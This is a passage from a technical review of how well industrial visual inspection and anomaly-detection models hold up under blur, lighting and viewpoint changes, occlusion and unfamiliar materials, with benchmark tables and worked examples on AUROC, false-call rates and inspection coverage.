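| MMR | Rebuilds masked parts of the image | 91.2% | 65.2% | 63% | 44.4% | 17.3% |
| CSFlow | Estimates how likely the features are | 87.9% | 59.4% | 75% | 37.1% | 3.6% |
| SimpleNet | Learns from artificially altered features | 80.7% | 56.5% | 79% | 31.4% | 3.4% |
| GLASS | Learns from artificial defects | 86.3% | 55.9% | 84% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
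| MSFlow | Estimates how likely the features are | 87.9% | 53.6% | 91% | 38.4% | 5.2% |
| DRAEM | Learns from artificial defects | 77.6% | 52.4% | 91% | 28.2% | 3.4% |
| RD4AD | Compares a student network with its teacher | 90.7% | 48.6% | 103% | 44.7% | 2.0% |

RD4AD fell from clearing the largest share of good parts to performing no better than chance. Its AUROC on clean images was within a point of PatchCore's, so the clean scores did not predict the difference. Baitieva and colleagues think PatchCore held up better because it ignores the first layer of its feature network, and that layer might contribute to RD4AD's drop in performance.

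PatchCore still loses accuracy when imaging conditions change. On one group of eight products, the share of good parts it cleared fell from 39.0% to 0.7%. On another group of three, its AUROC only dropped from 95.5% to 87.8%. Each image received a random mixture of changes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of blur from that of lighting or camera position.

Some of the drop in AUROC comes from the mixture itself. Suppose two sound parts score 1 and 2, and two defective parts score 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 100%. If the lamp dims and adds 5 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 2.5 now rejects every sound part. If the lamp flickers and adds 5 only to the first sound part, that part scores 6, higher than both defective parts, and the AUROC drops to 50%. A test that applies the same corruption to every image can therefore make a detector look robust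 even when its false-call rate has risen to 100%.

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left some images unchanged and darkened or zoomed out from the others at one of three strengths. Two of the best detectors, CSAD and SALAD, fell from AUROCs of 97.7% and 96.4% to 68.1% and 62.3%, losing 62% and 73% of their margin above chance. Many images of defect-free products received higher anomaly scores than the median defective image had before the changes.

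The defects were still detectable in the altered images. A classifier that Efe and Temizel trained on defect-free images and artificial faults lost less than one point on the same test, even when its training included no darkened or zoomed-out images. The other detectors' large losses came from comparing each image with a fixed model of normal appearance.

### Which corruptions hurt most?

*Multi-visual modality micro drone-based structural damage detection* (2025) is one of the more detailed studies that test corruptions separately. It compares its own detector, DetectorX, with others on photographs of damaged buildings. The table shows precision followed by recall.

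| Detector | Clean images | Strongest regular noise | Strongest lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorX | 88% / 84% | 72% / 70% | 70% / 68% |
| YOLOX-m | 86% / 82% | 70% / 69% | 68% / 66% |
| SSD500 | 70% / 67% | 54% / 51% | 53% / 50% |

Lighting changes reduced accuracy more than noise did for all three models, but only by one to three points on 585 test images. Fog was about as harmful as the lighting changes, and blur was less harmful. The study then tested much stronger blur, noise and fog. Fog did the most damage, and even DetectorX had precision and recall of only 38% to 44%.

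In *BoardVision*, Hill and Solaiman (2025) found almost no effect from lighting. Their YOLOv7 model inspects computer motherboards for loose screws, scratches and similar faults. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 on normal images, 0.957 on brighter ones and 0.963 on darker ones. Sharpening reduced it to 0.942, and the model missed about eight more of the 365 labelled items. The test set had only 45 images, and most of the labels in the full dataset mark ordinary screws and fans, which are much easier to see in poor light than a faint scratch. These results are therefore weak evidence that lighting doesn't matter.

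Models that answer questions about images also appear fairly stable, though less so on questions about defects. Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMAD*, gave small multimodal language models multiple-choice questions about industrial products, with motion blur on half the images and low light on the other half. Overall accuracy dropped by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, but many of the questions were about what the object was. On questions about defects in a single image, the best small model's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.9%, and a larger model's fell from 82.9% to 77.8%. The results don't separate the effects of blur and low light.

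Outside inspection, the order of severity can reverse. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, found that brightening lowered accuracy by an average of 43 points and blur by 9. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged animals and objects, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, but motion blur cut one model's score by 25%. Blur probably matters less for plant disease because a diseased patch on a leaf still looks like a patch when blurred, whereas finding a camouflaged outline depends on fine edges.

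Blur and brightening also hide some defects more than others. A blur 10 pixels wide reduces the contrast of a scratch 2 pixels wide to about a fifth, but hardly changes the middle of a stain 50 pixels wide. Brightening can instead leave a black scratch obvious while turning a pale stain and the metal around it equally white.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the studies define severity differently. The "high" noise in the building study had a standard deviation of 12 grey levels, while the mildest noise in the steel study was 15 and the first step in the aircraft study was probably about 26. The same model could therefore pass the first test and fail the other two. There is no general ranking of corruptions to rely on, so a factory that mainly needs to find fine scratches should test blur on its own scratches, up to the worst blur its line can produce.

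## Do systems hold up when lighting and viewpoint really change?

Darkening a photograph in software changes every pixel by the same rule, but dimming or moving a real lamp also changes where shadows fall, which edges catch the light and whether a scratch shows. Researchers therefore also test captured shifts, which are physical changes they make to lighting, viewpoint or other conditions and then photograph.

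Ideally, researchers photograph the same parts under both usual and new conditions, and train the detector only on photographs taken under the usual conditions. Any drop in its score on the other photographs then comes from the change in conditions. Not every dataset is built this way, which affects what the scores mean.

### The same scenes in regular and mixed lighting

MVTec AD 2 comes closest to this design. The dataset, by Heckler-Kram and colleagues, has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Several of the products are hard to inspect even in good light because they are transparent, shiny or piled on top of each other.

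The training images show only defect-free products in regular lighting. MVTec, the software company that publishes the dataset, provides two test sets with secret defect labels, one in regular lighting and one showing the same scenes in varied lighting. Each product appears under four to six lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and extra lamps. Because the labels are secret, researchers have to submit their results to MVTec's server and can't tune a threshold using the labels.

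*From Benchmarks to Reality* reports results from a 2025 competition on this dataset and results for seven older detectors. Competitors had to classify every pixel as defective or not, and the organisers scored these classifications with F1.

| Detector | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% | 13% |
| RD4AD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
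| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| DSR | 10.9% | 9.5% | 13% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |

MSFlow was the best of the older detectors in regular lighting but only fourth in mixed lighting. PatchCore's small relative loss doesn't show that it is robust, because its score was only 3.7% to begin with. The winner was far better than the older detectors in both conditions. Entrants to the 2026 competition, VAND 4.0, such as *SuperADD* (2026), used the same two test sets.

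These losses probably understate the effect of unfamiliar light. The organisers drew the lighting for the mixed set at random from all of a product's conditions, including the regular one, so some of its images have the same lighting as the training images.

The loss also depends on the combination of detector and product. *RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSFlow's score fell from 19.1% to 1.8% on rice but only from 47.6% to 38.1% on fruit jelly. On vials, MSFlow fell from 23.3% to 6.2%, while RD4AD went from 28.0% to 28.3%. An engineer can't assume that a detector that works well under new lighting on one product will do so on another.

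RoBiS came second in the 2025 competition. Its AU-PRO, calculated with at most 5% of defect-free pixels wrongly marked as defective, fell from 67.3% in regular lighting to 59.7% in mixed lighting. The score for wall plugs fell from 62.2% to 24.8%, which accounted for about three-fifths of the loss, while the score for fabric barely changed. When Li and colleagues scored whole images instead of pixels, the average F1 was 79.6% in regular lighting and 79.9% in mixed lighting. By that measure, the change in lighting would not have affected a factory that only needs to sort good parts from bad, but the drop in AU-PRO would have mattered to one that needs to measure or repair the damage.

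Settings chosen on older datasets can make the lighting problem worse. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested a detector that summarises the normal patterns in each image as a few "prototypes" and uses them to rebuild the image's features. On the original MVTec AD, the default of six prototypes did better than one, with an AUROC of 99.7% against 98.4%. On MVTec AD 2, one prototype did better in both regular and mixed lighting. Its AU-PRO was 37.1% in regular lighting and 34.0% in mixed lighting, a drop about half as large as the one with six prototypes, from 34.5% to 28.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

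### Why the fall from 92.7% to 53.8% is not a lighting effect

The drop is much larger between the two MVTec datasets. PatchCore's AU-PRO was 92.7% on the original and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, both with the usual 30% limit. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures but warns that the gap also reflects different products, defects and image shapes.

Li and colleagues found that more than 20% of the defects in MVTec AD 2 cover fewer than 281 pixels, and the smallest covers five. Shrinking an image from 2,448 × 2,048 pixels to 256 × 256 reduces a 281-pixel defect to fewer than four pixels. The older detectors also had low F1 scores even in regular lighting.

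Scores also depend on the test set-up. When Han and colleagues ran PatchCore on MVTec AD 2 themselves, its AU-PRO was 42.8%, 11 points below the other published figure. Liang and Osorio Rivera scored the same INP-Former predictions at 26.7% with a 5% limit on wrongly marked pixels and 54.9% with a 30% limit. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of lighting.

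### Moving the part or changing the background

In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) introduced the RobustAD dataset because they thought artificial changes often fail to capture the complexity of real changes on a production line. It has 4,370 images of three subjects: metal parts with dents, chips or pores; piles of packets with extra, missing or flipped packets; and circuit boards with scratches, melted solder or missing components.

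The researchers photographed each subject under standard conditions, then mostly changed one condition at a time. For example, they photographed the circuit boards in the morning, afternoon and evening, or moved the board by up to 10%. The table shows PatchCore's AUROC after training on the standard conditions.

| Change | Metal parts | Packets | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
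| Lighting | 96.6% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| Position | 89.5% | 61.7% (also rotated) | 67.2% |
| Rotation | 88.3% | – | 68.5% |
| Size in the image | 80.9% | 75.3% | – |
| Background | 74.9% and 83.5% | 51.2% | – |
| Shadows | – | 84.3% | 46.7% |
| Automatic white balance | – | – | 81.6% |

Changing the background and the colour of the box reduced PatchCore's score on packets from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Its stored patches include whatever was behind the packets in the training images. Changes in lighting lowered the packet score much less. For circuit boards, the change in daylight did less damage than shadows and small movements.

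All four detectors in the main comparison, including PatchCore, did better on metal parts in the new lighting. The light may have shown the dents more clearly, but the test images may also have been easier. The standard test set has 50 defective images and the new-lighting set has 80, so the images are not matched pairs like those in MVTec AD 2.

One of the circuit-board results also suggests that something besides the intended change affected the scores. The AUROC of PaDiM, which models the normal range of features at each position in the image, fell from almost 100% to 10.4% in the new lighting. That is far below chance, so PaDiM usually gave sound boards higher anomaly scores than defective ones, perhaps because the sound boards happened to be photographed in less familiar light. The detector clearly failed, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop the lighting alone caused.

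AeBAD, an earlier dataset of aero-engine blades, changes the background, lighting and viewpoint between training and testing. Han and colleagues quote a PatchCore AUROC of 71.0% on its main part, AeBAD-S, compared with 99.1% on the original MVTec AD. Again, the products also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, but they note that performance also falls substantially within AeBAD-S when the viewpoint changes.

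In tests on AeBAD-S, PatchCore outlined damage fairly well (85.1% AU-PRO) but was bad at telling damaged blades from sound ones (64.1% AUROC). One patch of glare is enough to make a sound blade look defective, but it may barely affect AU-PRO.

### Does it help to train on every condition?

Even if new conditions cause the problem, photographing all of them in advance may not be enough to solve it, as the M2AD dataset shows. In *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used 999 specimens of ten kinds of object, such as toy cars, dice and teapots, and deliberately damaged some of them. They put each specimen on a turntable in front of a fixed camera and photographed it from 12 angles, 30° apart, under ten combinations of five lamps at each angle, which gave 119,880 images.

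They then trained five detectors on defect-free images from all 120 combinations and tested them on single images. The best, Dinomaly, had an AUROC of 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on the original MVTec AD. RD++ scored 78.8%, CDO 72.2%, INP-Former 67.3% and MSFlow 60.5%.

The test included no lighting that was new to these detectors, so the scores do not measure the effect of a change in lighting. The scores are probably low because an undamaged surface can look very different across 120 combinations of angle and lighting, and a detector that accepts all those appearances as normal may also accept a faint scratch. Engineers who add lighting conditions to the training set should therefore check that the system still finds small defects.

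Some of the difficulty also comes from small defects, which can cover as few as four pixels in a 256 × 256 image. When Cao and colleagues doubled the width and height of the input images and combined the ten lightings for each view, Dinomaly's AUROC rose from 83.0% to 88.3%.

The single-image test is also easier than real inspection in one respect, because Cao and colleagues removed images in which separate defect detectors, trained on labelled damage, could not reliably find the defect. About 75% of the defective images remained. In some of the removed images, the angle or lighting had presumably made the damage invisible. A factory with one camera and one lamp would still get such images, although taking several views of each part might reveal some of the defects.

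An earlier dataset, RAD, also mixes conditions. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RAD*, photographed a metal work platform with holes in it, sometimes with a bolt, cable tie, sponge or piece of tape left on top. They varied the camera angle, lighting and blur, often in the same image, and tested 11 detectors. (A different dataset, also called *RAD*, contains photographs that a robotic arm took of everyday objects from 68 viewpoints.)

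PatchCore had an AUROC of 97.5% on the platform images, but a lower AU-PRO of 79.8%. The AUROC shows that a detector can work on messy photographs when the anomaly is as obvious as a stray bolt. However, Han and colleagues class this dataset as having no deliberate shift between training and testing, so the result does not show that PatchCore can handle new conditions.

Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the conditions separately, so their scores can't show which one did the most harm. In their example images, holes in unexpected places and bright spots from uneven lighting tended to cause false alarms. Blur lowered the anomaly scores of images with foreign objects, which makes a miss more likely.

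### Do simulated corruptions predict captured shifts?

Simulated tests are much cheaper than physical ones, so it would be useful if they gave the same results. Pemula and colleagues compared RobustAD with MVTec AD-C, a version of MVTec AD in which software has changed the images' brightness or contrast or added blur or noise.

The "average relative drop" is the average fall in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision but calculated for whole images. Despite the name, the published figures are in percentage points, with any improvement counted as zero.

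| Detector | Simulated: MVTec AD-C | Captured: metal parts | Captured: packets | Captured: circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNL | 0.6 | 8.2 | 29.0 | 66.4 |
| PatchCore | 0.9 | 3.4 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| RD4AD | 1.4 | 9.3 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| PaDiM | 2.8 | 12.2 | 38.1 | 57.8 |

Every detector looks robust on the simulated images, but none does on the packets or circuit boards. The simulated test, MVTec AD-C, was also a poor guide to which detector is most robust. GNL, which adjusts itself to the images it is testing, lost the least performance on that test but the most on circuit boards. The simulated test was somewhat better at identifying a weak detector, since PaDiM came last on it and on two of the three captured subjects.

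This comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulated changes in MVTec AD-C don't include moved parts or new backgrounds. It is closer to compare simulated brightness changes with real lighting changes. PatchCore lost 0.6 points when software changed the brightness. When the real lighting changed, it lost 5.2 points on packets and 21.0 on circuit boards, but gained 11.9 on metal parts. The products and the strength of the changes still differ, so these numbers can't give a conversion factor between simulated and real lighting.

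Simulated tests can also underestimate a detector's robustness. In the tests by Baitieva and colleagues, artificial changes reduced RD4AD to chance-level performance, yet it lost only 8% of its F1 score in the mixed lighting of MVTec AD 2. The two tests used different changes and products, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that how robust a detector appears may depend on the test.

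A better comparison would relight the regular-lighting photographs in MVTec AD 2 in software and check whether each detector's performance drops as much as it does on real photographs of the same scenes under different lighting. Until there is good evidence of this kind, engineers can use simulated corruptions to find weaknesses with little effort, but should not treat a pass as proof that a system will work under new lighting. The competition's organisers also moved from artificial changes in 2024 to real lighting changes in 2025.

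### How can false calls rise tenfold without changing the AUROC?

Most of the results above are AUROC or AU-PRO values, so they would not show the problem in the earlier dimming-lamp example, where every score rose and the old threshold stopped working.

Suppose a factory tests a detector on 100 sound parts and 10 defective ones and sets the threshold at 10. The parts get these scores:

- **Sound:** 80 parts score 6, 18 score 9 and two score 11.
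- **Defective:** one part scores 9.5, three score 11.5 and six score 15.

The system rejects two of the 100 sound parts, a false-call rate of 2%, and finds nine of the ten defective ones. The defective part scores higher in 998 of the 1,000 possible pairs of one defective and one sound part, so the AUROC is 99.8%.

Someone then replaces the lamp, and the new light adds 2 to every score. A sound part that scored 9 now scores 11, so the system rejects 20 sound parts instead of two. The AUROC stays the same. If the new lamp had lowered every score by 2, the system would have missed four of the ten defective parts.

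| Lighting | AUROC | False-call rate | Defective parts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 2% | 9 of 10 |
| New lamp adds 2 to every score | 99.8% | 20% | 10 of 10 |
| New lamp subtracts 2 from every score | 99.8% | 0% | 6 of 10 |

A researcher who looked only at the AUROC for the new lighting would miss both failures. Testing the old and new images together doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. If half the parts keep their original scores and the other half score 2 higher, the AUROC is still 99.3%, even though the system rejects 11% of the sound parts.

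Some benchmarks report the maximum F1, which is the F1 score at whichever threshold works best on the test images. This resets the threshold for the new lighting using labels that a factory wouldn't have. The competition on MVTec AD 2 avoided this by making entrants choose their thresholds without seeing the labels. But F1 still combines false calls and misses into one number, so it can't show which of them increased.

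The RoBiS results on fabric may include an example of this problem. AU-PRO was nearly the same in regular and mixed lighting (79.5% and 79.3%), but pixel-level F1 fell from 87.5% to 73.4%. The detector seems to have ranked the pixels about as well in mixed lighting but drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The lighting may not be the cause, however, because Li and colleagues used a smaller model to refine the outlines in the mixed set.

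After changing a lamp or camera, a factory can run 100 parts it knows are sound and count how many the system rejects. A jump from two to 20 would be obvious, and a new threshold can correct it if all the scores have shifted by a similar amount. A new threshold won't help much if glare raises the scores of only some parts, because the scores of sound and defective parts will then overlap.

Testing only sound parts can't show that the system has started to miss defects. If scores fall, as they did with blur on RAD, the false-call rate falls too, and the system appears to be working better. To check for misses, the factory also has to photograph known defective parts under the new conditions.

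## What happens when part of the surface is hidden?

Occlusion occurs when dirt, another object, shadow or the part's own shape hides some of the surface from the camera. A heap of stones or a layer of snow, for example, can hide a defect completely. Occlusion can cause the system to miss defects or report ones that aren't there, depending on how much of the defect is still visible and what the system looks for.

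If a bracket covers a whole crack, a system that looks for cracks reports nothing. A system that checks whether a bolt is present makes a false call when mud covers a sound bolt, because it reports the bolt as missing.

If a bracket hides 30 mm of a 50 mm crack, the system is more likely to miss the crack because it has less evidence. If it still finds the crack, it will underestimate the length.

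The covering material can also look like a defect. An anomaly detector trained on clean metal tends to flag mud, unless its threshold is so high that it also misses real damage.

### Rail fasteners under stones and snow

Some of the best measurements come from railways, where loose stones often cover the fasteners, the metal clips that hold the rails to the ties. In a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, University of Maryland researchers tested a detector on images of 85 miles of track. The researchers flagged ties where stones, equipment covers or other objects hid more than half of a fastener.

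| Ties included | Number of ties | Defective ties found | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ties | 200,763 | 98.36% | 0.38% |
| Clear ties and switches | 201,856 | 97.99% | 0.71% |
| All ties | 203,287 | 98.00% | 1.23% |

The last row adds 1,431 ties with hidden fasteners. They make up only 0.7% of the total but add about 1,060 false calls, so the detector wrongly rejected about three-quarters of the sound ones. It passes a fastener only if the image looks enough like a good fastener, and an image of stones covering the fastener does not.

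Detection stayed at 98%, but this doesn't show that the detector can find broken fasteners under stones. Only six of the 1,431 ties were known to be defective, and the researchers explain that parts of such ties were still visible. A broken fastener completely covered by stones would probably not count as a miss, because nobody could have labelled it from the photograph.

A neural network described in *Deep Multi-task Learning for Railway Track Inspection* (2015) missed only one of 1,052 defective ties on the same track, but its false-call rate was four times as high on all ties (1.01%) as on clear ones (0.25%). Current models may do better on clear ties, but they also can't inspect surfaces covered by stones.

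*An Investigation of Railway Fastener Detection Using Image Processing* (2021) tested two networks that classify photographs from a Swedish line by whether a fastener has both of its clamps, one or neither. Each classified about 94% of 450 test images correctly. Both were accurate when fasteners were partly covered, but most of the errors were on fasteners under heavy snow or stones.

The Swedish researchers then pasted a black box over one clamp of an undamaged fastening and enlarged the box in steps of 5%. One network was right until the box hid more than 70% of the clamp, and at 75% it reported the clamp as missing. The other was right until the box hid more than 75%. The test had only one image per step and no defective fastenings, so it measured false alarms but not missed defects. Even a correct answer at 70% shows only that the clamp is present, since the hidden part could be cracked.

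### Do pasted-on masks behave like real obstructions?

Testers can control exactly how much of an object is hidden by pasting a mask over it in the image. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026), a medical-imaging study, defines the hidden fraction as the area of the object under the mask divided by the object's full area. A mask over 300 of a clamp's 1,000 pixels hides 30% of the clamp. For inspection, testers should calculate the hidden fraction separately for the part and the defect, because a mask that hides 5% of a clamp can hide 100% of a crack in it.

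Models that recognise whole objects often tolerate a lot of masking. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested a model that estimates which way everyday objects are facing. Its accuracy fell from 79.8% with no mask to 74.8% with 40% of the object's bounding box covered, then to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. This tolerance doesn't extend to small cracks hidden under a mask, because the model can use the visible parts of a car to estimate its direction, but the visible part of a steel plate doesn't show whether the hidden part is cracked.

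Masks also differ from real obstructions, which have irregular edges and cast shadows. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found that artificial masks were a reasonable way to rank general recognition models by their robustness to real obstructions, but that the models did worse with diffuse obstructions than with solid ones. A test that covers part of the image with a single black box may therefore make an inspection system look more robust to foliage or scattered stones than it is.

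For many other structures, there is little evidence on how accuracy depends on how much of the surface is hidden. *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025) says fog and smoke make insulators hard to find, but that doesn't show how many damaged insulators a system would miss behind a tree. *Vehicular Road Crack Detection with Deep Learning* (2025) lists a dataset with tree shadows, fallen leaves and moss. An average score across these images can't separate the effect of a leaf over a crack from that of a shadow beside it. Good measurements for marine growth on underwater structures are also hard to find.

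### When dirt looks like damage

In *Sequential PatchCore*, Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025) measured how often a detector mistakes dirt for damage. They photographed aluminium plates with scratches, bumps and dents, and some of the plates also had water stains, fingerprints or stickers. They trained versions of PatchCore on real photographs of clean plates, computer-generated clean plates and computer-generated plates with water stains, and tested them only on real photographs.

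| Training images | Scratches found | Dents found | Water stains flagged | Fingerprints flagged | Stickers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, clean | 99.0% | 97.7% | 75.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Generated, clean | 97.5% | 98.5% | 52.5% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Generated, with water stains | 95.0% | 97.0% | 37.9% | 75.0% | 100% |

Adding artificial stains to the generated images reduced the share of real stains that the detector flagged from 52.5% to 37.9%, but raised the share of scratches it missed from 2.5% to 5.0%. Mao and colleagues think it missed more scratches because stains and defects have similar features, so a detector that accepts stains as normal becomes less sensitive to damage.

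The stain and fingerprint figures probably overstate the problem, because a single flagged pixel counted as a detection. The detector trained on real plates flagged only 4.3% of the fingerprint area, and some of those pixels may have belonged to nearby scratches.

*HLGFA* (2026) uses a similar remedy for hairs, stains and other contamination, adding artificial specks and stripes to the training images. The stripes can look like thin scratches, so the detector may miss more real scratches.

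Shadows can distort measurements of a detected defect. In *Robust Perspective Correction for Real-World Crack Evolution Tracking* (2025), a crack measured 36% larger in area and 14% longer in a photograph with a moving shadow than in one taken in even daylight. A maintenance team could mistake that difference for crack growth. The comparison used only two photographs, taken from different angles, so the shadow may not explain all of the difference.

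### How much does hidden surface reduce detection?

Coverage is the share of the surface to be inspected that the system imaged well enough to judge. A detection rate measured on clear images applies only to that share. If the system can't find flaws in the hidden part, the calculation is:

overall detection = share of flaws in the visible part × detection rate there

Suppose 15% of an aircraft panel is hidden and the system detects 95% of the flaws on the rest. If flaws are spread evenly, 85% of them are in the visible part, and overall detection is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%. If 30% of the flaws are in the hidden part, overall detection falls to 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%.

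| Situation | Surface hidden | Flaws in hidden part | Detection on visible part | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws spread evenly | 15% | 15% | 95% | 80.8% |
| Flaws concentrated in hidden part | 15% | 30% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Same panel, better model | 15% | 30% | 99% | 69.3% |
| Same panel, half the hidden part exposed | 7.5% | 15% | 95% | 80.8% |

The better model adds less than three points, and even a perfect one could not exceed 70%. Exposing half the hidden surface adds 14 points if that half contains half the hidden flaws.

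Coverage can be much lower than in this example. *Planning and Perception for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Object and Environmental Monitoring* (2024) simulated a drone inspecting bridges with a front-facing camera, which could see only 40% of the surface on average. The drone could not find cracks on the other 60%, and seeing most of that area would have required cameras facing up and down.

### Why flaws may favour hard-to-see places

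Corrosion needs moisture, which stays longest in joints and crevices and under dirt. These places are also hard to clean and repaint. Fatigue cracks tend to start where the part's shape concentrates stress, such as at corners, welds and holes. In a wide plate under tension, the stress at the edge of a small round hole is about three times the stress elsewhere. A bolt head or washer often covers that edge.

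Damage can also hide other damage. Researchers for the Federal Railroad Administration noted that most missing fasteners were on crumbled ties, where the hole left by the fastener was no longer visible.

The 30% in the example is invented, and the true share depends on the structure. Engineers can estimate it by dismantling some retired parts and recording where the flaws are. Without such records, they shouldn't assume that flaws are spread evenly.

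### Further views and cleaning

A second camera position can show what an obstacle hid from the first. *ASIP-Planner* (2026) chooses viewing angles for a drone inspecting indoor walls. It divides the walls into cells, gives higher scores to cells the drone has not seen, and adds up the scores of the cells visible from each angle. It then multiplies each total by (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle away from a straight-on view.

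For example, suppose a straight-on view shows ten unseen cells, each worth one point, and a view turned by 60° shows 16. The turned view scores 16 × 0.75 = 12, so the drone chooses it. But a vertical crack looks only half as wide from that angle, so a cell can be in view but not clear enough to judge.

In more than 20 simulated scenes, choosing the camera angle this way raised average coverage of the obstructed areas from 27% to 42%. More than half of those areas remained unseen, because turning the camera can't reveal a wall directly behind a cabinet.

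Multiple views can also help find a defective part in a group. *Odd-One-Out* (2024) compares similar objects in computer-generated scenes to find the defective one, usually from five views. In one example, a toy sheep's missing tail is visible in only one of the two views shown. The model had an AUROC of 86.75% on scenes with three to seven objects and 85.10% on scenes with eight to 12. The objects did not touch, and every defect was visible from at least one viewpoint, so the results may not apply to a heap of overlapping parts.

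Extra views can increase false calls. If each of five views has an independent 2% chance of a false call, and the system rejects a part when any view exceeds the threshold, it will reject 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of sound parts. Engineers therefore need to choose the threshold based on the false-call rate across all views combined.

Cleaning can expose the surface, although water stains left by washing may cause new false calls. The remedy also depends on whether the dirt is on the part or the camera. In field trials reported in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026), cement dust settled on both the conveyor belt and the lens, and the system sometimes missed small punctures under heavy dust. The paper recommends air jets or wipers for the camera, but these would not clean the belt.

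Where cleaning isn't practical, inspectors may need a different sensor. The Swedish researchers suggest eddy-current sensors, which detect metal magnetically through snow and stones. *Towards Realistic 3D Sonar Simulation* (2026) proposes sonar for inspecting underwater steel walls in harbours, where murky water often makes cameras unreliable.

### What should a coverage map record?

A coverage map divides the surface into small cells and records which ones the system has imaged well enough to judge. The average number of views per cell can hide large gaps in coverage. *Mapping-Guided Task Discovery and Allocation for Robotic Inspection of Underwater Structures* (2026) compared settings for planning a robot's inspection. One setting averaged 2.30 views per cell but left 21% of cells with none, while another averaged 2.85 and left 4% with none.

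A map based only on the camera's position and the structure's shape will show a muddy wall as inspected, so the system also has to check the images for glare, blur and material covering the surface. The track researchers trained a network to distinguish ten materials, including stones, concrete and fasteners, and expected that knowing which areas were under stones would greatly reduce false calls. *OASIC* (2026) instead uses an anomaly detector to mark obstructions such as vegetation and smoke by comparing the image with clean ones. This could help map hidden areas, but damage is also an anomaly, so an inspection system would need another way to tell moss from corrosion.

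The defect detector's confidence cannot reliably replace a coverage map. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots handling objects, one detector's confidence did not correlate with how much of the target was visible. Two other models' confidence fell somewhat as more of the target was hidden.

### Why can't software fill in the hidden part?

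Image-editing software can replace a sticker in a photo with realistic-looking metal, but like AI upscaling, it invents the detail it adds. It would draw the same metal whether or not a crack lay entirely under the sticker.

Filling in the hidden part can help estimate an object's outline. In *Seeing Through the Tool*, some models marked only the visible tissue, while others continued the outline behind a surgical instrument. If a crack disappears under one side of a sticker and reappears in line on the other, it probably continues underneath. The system should still record that section as inferred and not treat a filled-in surface as evidence that the hidden area has no defect.

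*OASIC* covers obstructions with plain grey instead of invented detail. An inspection system could do the same, provided it leaves the grey area out of the anomaly score and marks it as unseen.

### Reporting "no defect found" and "not seen" separately

An inspection report should distinguish areas the system inspected without finding a defect from areas it could not see. In *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026), eight people inspected between 58% and 85% of a virtual bridge in 15 minutes. Eye tracking showed that they had looked at some defects without recording them. Better judgement might have caught those defects, but not any on the parts they never inspected.

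Software can make the same distinction. *Anomaly Triplet-Net* (2025), which tracks progress in manual assembly, puts images in a separate group when a worker or object blocks the view, instead of guessing.

Suppose the panel with 30% of its flaws in the hidden 15% has 100 flaws. The system finds 66.5 on average, misses 3.5 in the visible part and cannot detect the 30 in the hidden part. After the maintenance team repairs every flaw the system found, the hidden part has almost 50 times as many flaws per square metre as the visible part. The inspection report should therefore give the location of the hidden areas as well as their size, so that the team can remove a cover or use another sensor there. It should also give the date someone last saw each area, because the same bracket may have blocked the view at every previous inspection.

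## Can a system inspect a material it has never seen?

Inspection systems encounter unfamiliar surfaces whenever a factory changes a supplier, a coating or a product. How badly they perform on these surfaces depends on what is new about them.

### A new finish, a new material or new defects

| What is new | Example | Anomaly detector trained on the old surface | Defect detector trained on the old defects |
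|---|---|---|---|
| The finish | A steel bracket that the factory now paints | Flags most sound parts | Often still finds dents, but may miss cracks that stand out less |
| The material, with familiar defects | A crack model moved from asphalt to stone | Flags most of the sound surface | Finds some cracks, and may mistake joints or grain for others |
| The material and the defects | A move from steel to carbon-fibre composite | Flags most of the sound surface | May draw no box around a wrinkle in the fibres, because steel has no such defect |

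The earlier bracket example shows why a higher threshold doesn't help. The memory bank held patches at (2, 2), (3, 2) and (8, 6), and the threshold was 2. Suppose the factory starts painting the brackets, and sound paint has the feature (2, 9). That is 6.71 from the nearest stored patch, so the system rejects every painted bracket. A crack through the paint, at (6, 8), is only 2.83 from the stored hole rim. The sound paint scores higher than the crack, so any threshold that passes the paint also passes the crack.

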